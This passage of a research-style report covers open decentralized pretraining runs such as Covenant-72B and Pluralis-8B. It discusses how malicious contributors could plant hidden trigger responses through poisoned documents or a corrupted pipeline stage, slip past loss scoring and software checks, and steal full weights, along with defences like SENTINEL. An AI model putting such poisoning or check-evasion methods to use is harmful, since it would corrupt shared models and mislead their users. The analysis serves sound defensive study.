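The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. A Covenant-72B contributor with the standard settings processed 11.8 million tokens per round, so a malicious contributor who can choose what to train on could process all the documents in one round. It's less clear how well the attack would work, because Souly and colleagues trained their models centrally, while an open run averages each contributor's update with many others.

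A loss score like Gauntlet's would probably miss such an attack. In a random sample of a million tokens, fewer than two would come from poisoned documents. Even if the validator drew a poisoned document, an update that had learned the hidden response would predict it better and receive a higher score.

Robust averaging isn't a good answer either. If one contributor in 20 has learned something the others haven't, a strict averaging rule treats that contributor's update as an outlier. This may remove a hidden response, but it would also remove a rare fact that only that contributor's text mentioned.

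Later training can weaken the effects of poisoned text. When Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, a hidden instruction to switch from English to German gradually became less reliable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that uses public discussion pages to make models favour one answer over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. This bias has no trigger phrase, so it may be easier to train away than a response that ordinary text never activates.

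A network can also test how updates change a model's behaviour. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) studies groups whose members fine-tune small add-ons, called adapters, and exchange them with their neighbours. One malicious member could give its neighbours' models a hidden response. In the paper's defence, each member compares how incoming adapters behave with how its own behaves, and rejects suspicious ones before averaging. This cut the attack's average success rate among the neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. However, each member needs an adapter of its own that it can trust, and in a pretraining run everyone shares the same model. Once that model has a hidden response, the only clean version left for comparison is an old checkpoint.

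### Corrupted activations in a pipeline

In a pipeline, the machines that hold copies of the same stage average their weights, and a robust averaging rule could protect that step. It would not stop false activations, because they spread to later stages before any averaging takes place.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, describe a defence from Pluralis, the company behind Pluralis-8B. Trusted computers called verifiers sit between the stages and keep a running average, *m*, of what each stage normally sends:

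*m* ← β*m* + (1 − β) × average of the stage's current activations

They do the same for the gradients that travel back. A verifier compares each machine's output with the running average in four ways, for instance by counting how many numbers have the opposite sign. It flags outputs that fall well outside the stage's usual range. Five violations lead to a ban, though a machine can clear a violation with 100 good steps in a row. An output more than 100 times over the limit leads to an immediate ban. When a verifier flags a machine, it warns the later verifiers so they don't flag honest machines for an error that came from an earlier one.

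The verifiers don't repeat any of the model's computation, so they can run on ordinary CPUs. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested them on a 600-million-parameter model with 16 stages and eight machines per stage, two of them malicious.

| What the malicious machines sent | Final loss without verifiers | Final loss with verifiers | Attackers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest results | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
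| Zeros instead of activations | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients multiplied by −1 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

The verifiers caught the attacks that would have ruined the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that the missed attacks had little effect, which is supported by a proof that undetected errors can move the final model only in proportion to the detection limit. But the last row shows an increase of 0.17, more than the gap between the best and worst compression methods in Sarfi and colleagues' comparison. The models and data differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but a run's operator would want to avoid an increase that large.

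The results were weaker in harder tests. When three of every eight machines were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, the verifiers found 92% of them, but about one in six of the machines they flagged was honest. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 machines, they found 69% of the malicious machines, and the loss rose from 3.67 to 3.71.

SENTINEL also relies on a good deal of trust. The verifiers and every machine in the first and last stages must be honest. Everyone must also be honest during a warm-up period at the start of training, which took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in these tests. Afterwards, each stage needs an honest majority. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many malicious machines a run can tolerate if it assigns machines to stages at random. For seven stages of 100 machines, the formula gives a limit of 223 out of 700 with 99% confidence. For 16 stages of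 eight machines, as in the main test, it gives no guarantee, because a small stage can easily end up with a malicious majority by chance.

SENTINEL also does not cover hidden behaviours. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a participant holding one middle stage could plant a hidden behaviour with almost no change in the loss, and that the behaviour partly survived later safety training. They fine-tuned a billion-parameter model, so the result may not carry over to pretraining.

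Pluralis's earlier public run used much simpler protection. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin writes that more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards trained the 7.5-billion-parameter Node-0 with only a "weak form of verification", which checked that contributors were running the right code. Snewin adds that the network should eventually use robust averaging and check each stage. For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues describe a similar software check when machines joined, along with monitoring of each machine's gradients.

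### What open runs use instead

Lidin and colleagues considered the more sophisticated robust rules for Gauntlet but decided against them, writing that many add a lot of overhead or slow down training. For Templar-1B, they scaled every update to the same length before averaging, then kept only the sign of each entry in the average. For Covenant-72B, they scaled updates relative to the group's median length and dropped the sign step.

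Scaling updates takes almost no computation and stops the crudest attack. It assumes little about honest updates beyond similar length, which is reasonable if everyone trains on the same kind of text. Lidin and colleagues report that scaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty and malicious contributors in practice. In simulations where everyone cooperated, it didn't slow training.

Karimireddy and colleagues give a simple argument for the method. If no honest update is longer than ρ, and the network shortens any longer update to ρ, then a share δ of bad contributors can move the average by at most δρ. For example, one bad contributor out of 20 can move it by at most 5% of ρ.

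However, 5% of one update can be a large part of the average. Honest updates are noisy and point in different directions, so they partly cancel, while coordinated attackers can all send the same update. In an extreme case, where 11 honest updates of length 1 are all orthogonal, their sum has a length of √11, or about 3.3. Four identical malicious updates of length 1 have a sum of length 4 and would outweigh them. Real honest updates share some direction, so their sum is longer, but the example shows why scaling doesn't guarantee safety against any particular share of attackers. Scaling also limits only the total length of an update, so a contributor could concentrate all of it on a few weights.

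Open runs therefore rely on scoring to keep most bad updates out of the average, and on scaling to limit the harm from those that get in. None of the robust rules can handle a dishonest majority, but a validator that measures the loss can reject any number of bad updates if it tests them and they raise the loss on ordinary text.

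## Open pretraining runs: Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B

In the Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B runs, strangers could use their own machines to change the model's weights without a person approving each of them. The developers describe both runs as permissionless, but their conditions for joining were very different.

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 72.7 billion parameters | 8.6 billion parameters |
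| Training text | About 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| How to join | Buy a slot on Bittensor's Subnet 3 | Log in with an account and pass automatic checks |
| Hardware needed | Eight B200 processors, in practice | One consumer or workstation graphics card |
| Places | 20 updates in each average | 60 outside machines at a time |

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI started the Covenant-72B run on 12 September 2025 and published its technical report in March 2026. It announced that anyone could take part with "no approval process required", but added that contributors needed at least eight B200 GPUs "to be competitive". A 72-billion-parameter model wouldn't fit on a single gaming card, and the scoring system excluded smaller contributors without anyone having to reject them.

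Contributors had 20 minutes to train in each round, enough for 30 local steps with the standard software. They then uploaded their updates, the validator chose which ones to use, and every contributor downloaded those. Newcomers and contributors who had fallen out of sync started from a checkpoint kept by the validator with the most stake. That validator sometimes ran out of memory because of the model's size, and contributors could then lose track of the current weights.

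In an average round, 24.4 identities submitted an update, and the validator left out 7.5 of these updates. The limit of 20 explains only part of this. On average, three places stayed empty even though there were more submissions than places, so the validator was probably rejecting updates rather than just picking the best 20. Lidin and colleagues say that updates could fail a check, look poor or appear to be copies, but don't report how many were left out for each reason.

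If everyone who submitted had done the standard amount of work, the network would have discarded 31% of it. The run's reported efficiency doesn't account for this loss.

Open participation also made the run hard to plan. Fewer contributors joined than expected, so the developers paused the scheduled decline in the learning rate (AdamW's step size) for 13,500 local steps, about a week, to train on enough text. When the loss later stopped falling, they cut the outer step size from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

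Even the reported total of 1.1 trillion training tokens is an estimate. Multiplying an average of 16.9 contributors per round by the standard 11.8 million tokens each and by 6,190 rounds gives 1.23 trillion, which is 12% more. Covenant AI applies a correction for failed uploads, which may explain the difference.

#### Could the updates travel in 70 seconds?

Lidin and colleagues report that contributors spent an average of 70 seconds per round on communication and 94.5% of their time training. They assume that no contributor uploaded faster than 110 megabits per second or downloaded faster than 500, but these numbers are inconsistent with one another.

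The model's 72.7 billion weights form 17.8 million blocks. At 896 bits per block, one compressed update is 15.9 gigabits, or about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second takes 145 seconds, twice the time reported for the whole exchange. Each contributor then has to download the others' files, which takes far longer.

The report also gives a communication time of 12 seconds for an earlier 8-billion-parameter test with 15 contributors and the same connection limits. The table uses the same calculation for both runs, assuming that the smaller test used the same compression and that a typical round of Covenant-72B had 17 contributors.

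| | Covenant-72B | Earlier 8B test |
|---|---|---|
| Upload at 110 megabits per second | 145 s | 16 s |
| Download of the other files at 500 megabits per second | 509 s | 49 s |
| Reported time for all communication | 70 s | 12 s |
| Upload and download if the limits were in megabytes | 82 s | 8 s |

The report gives a theoretical minimum of 7.36 bits for recording each entry's position, instead of the 12 bits used. Even at that minimum, the upload would take 97 seconds. Contributors who finished their 30 steps early could have uploaded before the 20 minutes were up, but they couldn't have downloaded the chosen files early because the validator hadn't chosen them yet.

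The last row suggests that the report gives the limits in megabits instead of megabytes by mistake. This is only a guess, as Lidin and colleagues don't mention it, but both reported times would be roughly right if the limits were 110 and 500 megabytes per second. Contributors would then have had connections of up to 4 gigabits per second, which are common in data centres but rare in homes. If the limits were in megabits, a round would have taken about 31 minutes rather than 21, and contributors would have spent about 65% of their time training, less than the report states.

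#### Results

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B against two centrally trained models of similar size and two earlier decentralized ones. The prompts included no example questions, which probably explains why INTELLECT-1 scored lower than in Prime Intellect's own tests. WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify who or what a pronoun refers to.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience-40B |
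|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72B | 65B | 70B | 10B | 40B |
| Tokens | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T | 1T | 1.2T |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 | 24.2 |

Covenant-72B is clearly the best of the three decentralized models and performs about as well as K2. It comes fairly close to LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. The last column has information about Consilience that is missing from Nous Research's own account. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the planned 20 trillion, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing.

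The lead on MMLU came from the last 90 of the 6,190 rounds, when the developers switched from ordinary web text to a mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. These rounds raised Covenant-72B's score from 62.5, which was below both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, to 67.1. The technique is fair, since centralized developers also finish their runs this way, but the gain reflects the choice of text more than training over the internet.

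The comparison models are old. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in July 2023, more than two and a half years before the Covenant-72B report, and K2's report dates from January 2025. The benchmarks show that an open network can produce a model similar to a good centralized one from 2023.

### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis trained its model from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and ran the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps on its own machines. It then opened the run to the public, and 330 outside machines took part. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators, many of whom they don't know personally.

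Far more people wanted to join the run than its 60 places could hold. The server rejected 99.98% of the 3.3 million requests it received, 89% of the time because the run was full. Most requests came from software that kept retrying, so the rejection rate overstates how hard it was to get in. Counted by internet address, 208 of 612 applicants got in at least once. The typical successful applicant waited 5.8 hours, though a few waited for days.

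Pluralis required applicants to have a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, a 200-megabit connection and network latency of no more than 80 milliseconds. It accepted consumer and workstation cards, plus one data-centre card, the L40S, and excluded more powerful processors to test the system under difficult conditions. The latency limit also ruled out much of the world. Pluralis Research's *Agora Client*, a guide for contributors, advises using a machine in North America because the other machines are there.

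#### How the Authorizer admits a machine

A central server called the Authorizer decides which machines can join.

1. The contributor starts the client software and logs in. The server records the account and the machine.
2. The server checks the machine's hardware and connection, whether other machines can reach it, and whether it is running an unmodified copy of the client.
3. If there is room, the machine joins a queue. The server assigns it to whichever stage of the model needs more capacity, and the machine downloads that stage's weights while it waits.
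4. The server issues a signed credential containing the machine's identity, its public key and an expiry date.
5. When two machines connect, each checks the signature on the other's credential. Each also has to sign a new message with its private key, so a stolen copy of a credential is useless without the key.

Pluralis-8B was permissionless in the sense that admission was automatic, but the operator could exclude anyone. Staff could change the entry requirements during a run, ban an account, or remove a machine by refusing to renew its credential. Machines could communicate with one another without contacting the server each time.

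The account requirement somewhat limits fake identities. According to Pluralis Research's *Advanced*, another page of the guide, each machine's key is tied to an account at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and each account can have up to five active machines. If the same limit applied to Pluralis-8B, twelve accounts could have filled all 60 places. Opening twelve accounts is easy, so the need for 60 suitable graphics cards was probably the stronger protection.

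#### What the software check can prove

The software check is meant to stop contributors from corrupting gradients or poisoning the model. Avraham and colleagues say it confirms that a machine is running "a legitimate, unmodified build of the client", but don't explain how it does so.

The server can check only what the contributor's machine sends it, whatever method it uses. A typical check hashes the program's files and compares the result with the expected value. Someone who controls the machine can hash an untouched copy and run a modified one. They can also modify something the client depends on instead of the client itself, such as the mathematics library or the graphics driver, or alter the numbers before they leave the machine. The source code is public, and *Advanced* explains how to build and launch the client by hand, so an attacker could study the check before trying to get around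 it.

The credential doesn't solve this. It shows that a machine with a certain key was admitted earlier, not what the machine is running now.

The check is still useful because it can catch outdated copies and careless modifications, and it makes attacks harder. Closed ports, invalid logins and outdated or modified clients together accounted for less than 0.5% of the refusals. A well-disguised modified client would have passed, so this figure doesn't show that modified clients were rare. To prove that a machine did honest work, Pluralis would need trusted hardware or somebody to repeat the computation.

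#### The parts Pluralis kept

Contributors' machines could hold only the five middle stages of the model. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, as well as the trainers, which are lightweight programs that choose the text and carry activations between stages. Each middle stage had four Pluralis machines and about twelve from contributors, and only the Pluralis machines computed the averages. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

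Restricting these roles prevented several kinds of attack. Contributors couldn't choose the training text or misreport the loss, as a machine in IOTA's last layer could. They also couldn't tamper with the running totals, as any machine in INTELLECT-1's ring could. But they could still send false activations, gradients and weights.

The weights are the most worrying of these. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage averaged 5% of their weights, so it took 400 steps to cover them all. Machines that had processed more text had more influence on the average, and each machine counted its own text. The report describes no check on that count and no rule for rejecting unusual weights. A contributor with modified software could therefore have claimed to have processed a huge amount of text and moved the stage's weights toward any values they chose.

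Newcomers' weights didn't count for their first 500 steps, which took roughly seven hours at about 50 seconds a step. For the first 400 steps, newcomers only received averages, and for the next 100 they also processed text. This wait protected the model from outdated weights and showed whether a machine could keep up, but an attacker could behave well until it was over.

Pluralis also describes Agora as a system in which "no single party ever possesses the full weights". No individual contributor had them all, but Pluralis itself did, because it had machines in all seven stages.

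#### Who supplied the computing power

Avraham and colleagues give the combined peak speed of each stage during a stable part of the run, in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). They don't separate Pluralis's share of the middle stages from the contributors' share, but their figures allow an estimate. Pluralis's 24 machines in the first and last stages averaged 504 TFLOP/s each, the same figure their report gives for one RTX PRO 6000 card. If Pluralis's 20 machines in the middle stages had the same card, the shares were as follows.

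| | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis, first and last stages | 12,091 | 30% |
| Pluralis, middle stages (estimate) | 10,080 | 25% |
| Contributors (estimate) | 17,580 | 44% |

An early snapshot of Pluralis Research's public dashboard supports the assumption. It shows a total of 28,420 TFLOP/s, 92% of it from Pluralis. Before the run opened, Pluralis had eight machines in each of the seven stages. At 504 TFLOP/s each, those 56 machines would provide 28,224 TFLOP/s, close to the dashboard's total.

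Contributors did less than 44% of the actual work because some stages were busier than others. The first and last stages were busy more than 80% of the time, but the middle stages only about 45%, partly because Pluralis kept spare capacity there in case contributors left. Adjusting for how much of its peak speed each stage used puts Pluralis's share of the computation at about 65% and contributors' at 35%. The contributors' share was substantial, but Pluralis could have trained the model without them, as it did for the first 5,000 steps.

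#### Efficiency and results

The Pluralis-8B run processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its machines could have performed. A centralized run of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on H100s processes about 6.7, so Pluralis-8B was 63% as efficient despite using gaming cards on ordinary internet connections. Delay mattered more than bandwidth. Machines with delays under 20 milliseconds processed an average of 98 batches a minute, compared with 58 for those near the 80-millisecond limit, though the higher-delay group also had weaker cards.

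The 63% measures only how fast the machines processed text. To test how well the model learned, Avraham and colleagues trained the same model on a reliable central cluster for 27,000 steps. Its loss was slightly lower than Pluralis-8B's at the same point. Both runs used compressed activations and occasional averaging, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines but not any harm from those methods. In separate tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, the activation compression did no visible harm.

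Pluralis-8B finished with a loss of 2.41. Avraham and colleagues measure success by loss rather than benchmark scores, which makes the model hard to compare with Covenant-72B. The run also stopped 39% of the way through its planned 154,900-step learning-rate schedule, while the learning rate was still well above its planned final value. Developers usually lower the rate almost to zero before finishing, because this tends to improve the model.

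### Faults, attacks and missing measurements

Pluralis-8B is good evidence that training can survive unreliable machines. Contributors left 607 times during the run. When a large group left together around step 40,000, the loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps without manual intervention.

Before the run, Avraham and colleagues also deliberately caused failures in tests with the 1-billion-parameter model. Training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round of averaging, and sped up again once the failing machines were gone. In response, the developers programmed the client to shut itself down if it failed two rounds out of three.

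All of these machines failed by going silent, running late or disconnecting, and none sent false numbers. An attacker could also delete the rule that shuts down a failing client, because it runs on the attacker's own computer. Pluralis Research expects that some people will eventually join to disrupt training, and its *Overview* lists defences against them as future work, "not yet implemented". SENTINEL, the company's method for detecting corrupted activations, would be an obvious candidate.

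Covenant-72B was a more serious test of how training holds up against dishonesty, because contributors could earn money by cheating and a validator was trying to catch them. The validator left out almost a third of the submissions, and the finished model works well. Nobody managed to ruin the model, either because the defences worked or because nobody tried very hard. People who mine for tokens have a reason to be lazy but also a reason to keep the subnet valuable, so they are poor stand-ins for an attacker who wants to do damage.

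The report doesn't give the numbers needed to judge the defences. The 7.5 updates left out each round could have come from cheats, or from honest contributors who had slow connections or were less productive than their rivals. It's also unknown how many copied or lazy updates got into the average. Neither report describes a search for hidden responses.

The developers could measure most of this by attacking a copy of their own system. They would add contributors that copy others' work, skip some of their own, or train on text containing a trigger phrase. They would then record how often the validator accepted these contributors' updates and whether the finished model responded to the phrase. Running a second copy without attackers would show how much harm the attacks did. Using a model of about a billion parameters, the size of Templar-1B, would make the test affordable, although the results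 might not fully apply to a larger model.

### Later open runs

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest open pretraining run completed by early December 2026. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, or 16 times the 3.1 × 10²² that Avraham and colleagues measured for Pluralis-8B.

Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* lists one later run, Pluralis-13B, from September 2026. It had more parameters than Pluralis-8B but trained on only 62.4 billion tokens, so it took about a sixth as much computation. Pluralis describes it as a systems test.

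The test used a redesigned version of Agora. In Pluralis-8B, the machines found one another through a directory distributed across all of them. Once contributors joined, lookups took nine to ten times as long because requests sometimes passed through slow home connections. Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture* describes the replacement, a central directory on the company's own servers. The new design also removes the trainers, so contributors' machines pass activations directly to one another. The data no longer passes through Pluralis, but the machines still need its servers to find one another.

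## Who controls an open training network

Strangers supplied much of the hardware for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B but made few of the decisions. People who describe a model as outside any developer's control may be referring to different powers. For example, a developer can let anyone join a run and still decide when it stops. The table shows who held each of seven such powers in four runs.

| Power | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche (Consilience-40B) | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
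|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the data and code | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI, though contributors could change their own software and text | Pluralis |
| Admit contributors | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | The blockchain, automatically, for a fee | Pluralis's server, automatically |
| Score work | Nobody | Nobody | Validators | Nobody, though Pluralis monitored for faults |
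| Publish the official checkpoint | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | The validator with the most stake | Pluralis |
| Stop the run | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI, in practice | Pluralis |
| Hold the full weights | Every contributor | Every client | Every contributor | Pluralis |
| Restrict later use | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Pluralis, while it keeps the weights private |

Nous Research appears to control Psyche's checkpoint and decide when training stops, but this is an inference from the company's whitelist and its later decision to move on to smaller runs.

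"Permissionless" describes only the second row. Pluralis admitted strangers automatically but kept control of nearly everything else. Its machines saved checkpoints to cloud storage and contributors loaded their starting weights from there, so Pluralis decided what every newcomer began with. Some of this control was for reliability. Avraham and colleagues explain that if a contributor had left while computing part of an average, every machine would have had to keep its own old values for that part. They hope to eventually build a protocol that needs no central orchestration.

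The power to stop a run also depends on who holds the weights. Prime Intellect could have shut down INTELLECT-1's private network, but the contributors had complete copies of the model and could have continued without the company. Pluralis could have ended its run permanently by switching off the first and last stages and deleting its checkpoints, because no contributor had the layers in those stages.

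### How validators agree on pay

In Covenant-72B, validators decided whose work counted. Bittensor combines the scores of several validators using Yuma consensus. For each contributor, it finds the highest score that validators holding at least half of the stake matched or exceeded. It lowers any higher scores to that level, then averages all the scores, weighted by stake.

Suppose one validator has 60% of the stake and two others have 25% and 15%. If the large validator gives a contributor 2% of the pay and the others give it 10%, the consensus is 2%, because only 40% of the stake supports anything higher. The contributor gets 2%. If the large validator gives 10% and the others give 2%, the consensus is 10%, and the contributor's average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8%. (The chain then rescales the results so that everyone's shares add up to 100%.)

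A validator with more than half of the stake can therefore hold anyone's pay down, and can raise it considerably on its own. Lui and Sun found that fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake on more than half of the subnets, so a small group of owners could control pay on many subnets.

Validators earn more when their scores agree with the consensus, which gives lazy validators a reason to copy others' scores. Bittensor encrypts new scores so that nobody can read them until a set time, so copiers can see only old ones.

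### One validator chooses the updates

Gauntlet uses the consensus to set pay, but the validator with the most stake supplies both the checkpoints and the list of contributors whose updates everyone averages. Lidin and colleagues chose this design for simplicity and say later versions could decentralize both jobs.

Each validator tests only a few randomly chosen contributors per round, so two honest validators could easily disagree about who belongs in the top 15. Without a single list, contributors could follow different validators' lists, and their copies of the model would drift apart. Contributors run their own software and can ignore the official list, but they would then fail the synchronization check and lose pay.

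However, a validator can have the most stake with far less than a majority. Suppose one validator has 24% of the stake and four others have 19% each. The largest can't set anyone's pay alone under Yuma consensus, but it chooses every update that enters the model. It could leave out honest contributors' updates or include a harmful one that the other four had scored badly.

Bittensor may extend this arrangement to miners' pay. Its *Releases* lists an upcoming option called Null Consensus, in which the validator with the most stake would determine what miners earn. Each subnet could choose whether to use it.

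### The keys above the subnets

Validators work within rules that other people can change. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, a group called the Triumvirate controls software upgrades and other privileged operations through three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation. Token holders have no on-chain vote. In its developer documentation, Bittensor says that two of the three keys are enough to authorize these operations, and calls this a "centralized model" that it needs to replace.

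Under the planned replacement, a group of about 20 approved members would submit proposals, and the Triumvirate would have seven days to vote on each one. If a proposal passed, 16 leading validators and 16 leading subnet owners would have up to two more days to cancel it with a 51% vote. Otherwise, it would take effect automatically. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated in August, says the system was not yet in use. It also warns that this second vote adds no check on the Triumvirate until people fill those 32 seats.

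### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

A public dispute over these arrangements began a month after the Covenant-72B report. The two sides had worked together before. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, was an engineering manager at the Opentensor Foundation in 2024, according to kaijmorris in *Conviction*. Dare also wrote the Gauntlet paper with Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves and others. By 2026, Covenant AI ran three subnets, including Subnet 3, where it had trained Covenant-72B.

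On 9 April 2026, Dare announced that Covenant AI was leaving the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes him as saying that Steeves "maintains effective control over the triumvirate" and makes changes without consensus. Dare accused Steeves of suspending the network's payments to Covenant AI's subnets, removing the company's moderation powers in its chat channels and deprecating its infrastructure. He also said that Steeves had timed large token sales to pressure the company.

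Steeves answered the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) gives his replies:

- He had no power to suspend payments. He had sold some of the subnets' tokens because the subnets weren't running and were withholding almost all of their miners' pay. This changed the payments in the same way as anyone else's sale would.
- He had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism in a chat channel, but had not removed him as a moderator.
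- He didn't know what "deprecating infrastructure" referred to.
- His sales amounted to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three keys.

The two accounts of the payments could both be true. Bittensor's payments to a subnet depend on trading in that subnet's token, so a large holder can reduce them by selling, without any special access. Steeves may have had no administrative power to cut off Covenant AI but still had enough money to hurt it. His description of the subnet also fits an earlier TAO Daily report that Subnet 3 withheld at least 95% of miners' pay between training runs. The public ledger could establish the size and timing of the sales, but not whether one person directs the other keyholders.

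TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) reports that Dare also sold, exchanging subnet tokens from his wallets for about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement. TAO Daily is a community site that generally promotes Bittensor, but it bases this claim on ledger records. The sale gave Dare's critics a reason to question his motives, but it doesn't affect whether he was right about who controls the network.

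### What happened to Subnet 3

Steeves restarted training on Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) dates the first model, a new one with 0.9 billion parameters, to 13 April, four days after the exit. Participants now competed with complete models instead of training one together, as they had under Gauntlet. Steeves said he had written the original version of Templar's mechanism, but he now called it limited because it forced everyone to use the same hardware.

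Dare still had the subnet's owner key, so Steeves urged people not to buy its token. About two days after the exit, Steeves had said his side had enough stake to move ownership to former Covenant AI developers, according to TAO Daily's *Is Subnet 3 a Buy Right Now?*. The rules at the time did not allow this. Steeves later explained that nobody could change an owner key and that the departed team was still receiving 18% of the subnet's payments, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers*.

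Steeves could probably restart the subnet without the key because validators, not owners, decide which miners get paid. When someone asked about hostile takeovers on the community call, he said a new owner would have a key but no working subnet if validators refused to cooperate.

#### Making owners replaceable

Bittensor then changed the rules so that token holders could replace an owner. Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, describes a score called conviction, which people build up by locking a subnet's tokens in support of a particular key. Under a permanent lock, a challenger's conviction after *t* days is

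conviction = tokens locked × (1 − e^(−*t*/43))

At first, a subnet more than a year old went to the key with the most conviction once total conviction reached 10% of the subnet's tokens. This made some takeovers cheap, and an owner's defensive locks counted towards the 10%. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) announced a stricter rule in August. The winning key now needs more than 18% on its own, not counting tokens that the protocol owns or has destroyed. A challenger who locks 20% of the eligible tokens needs 99 days to reach that threshold, and one who locks 30% needs 39 days. The estimated median cost of a takeover rose from 1,765 to 3,915 TAO.

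An owner's conviction takes effect immediately, so an owner with enough tokens can always respond in time. The rule therefore works best against owners who have sold their tokens and left, as Covenant AI did, and does little against an owner who is determined to stay and can afford to.

Bittensor also reported that the owner's key had the most conviction on every subnet old enough for a takeover. This would be true of Subnet 3 whether Dare still owned it or someone had replaced him, so it's unclear whether its ownership changed. Steeves had planned to let token holders reclaim Covenant AI's three subnets first, but TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that takeovers could begin only after a further privileged transaction. The process for making owners accountable therefore depended on the Triumvirate.

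### Replacing an operator and stopping a run

The restart is decent evidence that an open network can survive the loss of its operator. The miners, the payment system and the subnet's place on the chain all remained. But the new operator, Steeves, had co-founded Bittensor, knew the old system and had a large stake, so the episode doesn't show that an ordinary group of contributors could have done the same. He was also slower than he had hoped. He predicted a 30-billion-parameter model within a month, but the first competition ended in August with an 8.6-billion-parameter model. dendriteholdings lists him as the first author of that model's technical report. The subnet's next model starts from random weights. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes it as having about 110 billion parameters.

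The episode is weaker evidence about stopping a run, because Covenant-72B was already finished. It does show that an operator can withdraw overnight without being able to stop anyone else. If Covenant AI had left halfway through Covenant-72B, contributors could have continued from their own copies. They would have needed someone to list the updates to average and, to keep the run at its usual size, about 135 B200 processors.

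Two Triumvirate members could probably end the payments by changing the chain's software. That would remove most contributors' reason to take part, but they would still have the weights on their machines. Anyone willing to pay for the electricity and hardware could continue the training elsewhere.

### Open weights and unextractable models

Once developers publish a model's weights, no one can take them back, and anyone can copy them, study them and train them further, including to remove safety training. Teutonic-I, for example, has an Apache 2.0 licence, and dendriteholdings says that "no safety alignment is documented" for it. Users who want safeguards have to add them themselves.

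Pluralis wants to build models that nobody can copy in full. *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024) defines a model as unextractable if no group of participants can obtain a usable copy with less computation than training one would take. Contributors would each hold part of the model and earn credentials in proportion to their work. A user would need a credential to run the model and could buy one from a contributor.

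Long proposes that contributors own the model, mainly because a large run costs too much for volunteers and contributors can't charge for a model that everyone can download. Ownership should also give them a reason to care about quality, whereas someone who earns a fixed rate per operation gains nothing from a better model. Early contributors would take more risk and get a larger share. One of Long's examples allocates ownership in proportion to the model's current loss, so an hour of computing when the loss is 10 would earn four times as much ownership as an hour when it is 2.5.

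Splitting the model among contributors doesn't make it unextractable if one person can control machines in every stage. Suppose the network assigns machines to *S* stages at random, with *r* machines in each stage, and an attacker controls a share *p* of them. The chance that the attacker has at least one machine in every stage is roughly

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*)^*S*

The table uses 16 machines per stage, about the number in each of Pluralis-8B's middle stages.

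| Attacker's share of machines | 7 stages | 70 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 24% | Less than one in a million |
| 20% | 82% | 14% |

Averaging rules can often tolerate a large minority of attackers, but an attacker needs only one machine in each stage to steal the full weights. Spare copies of a stage protect the run when machines leave, but they also make the weights easier to steal. Long expects the approach to work only for large models, which is consistent with the last column of the table.

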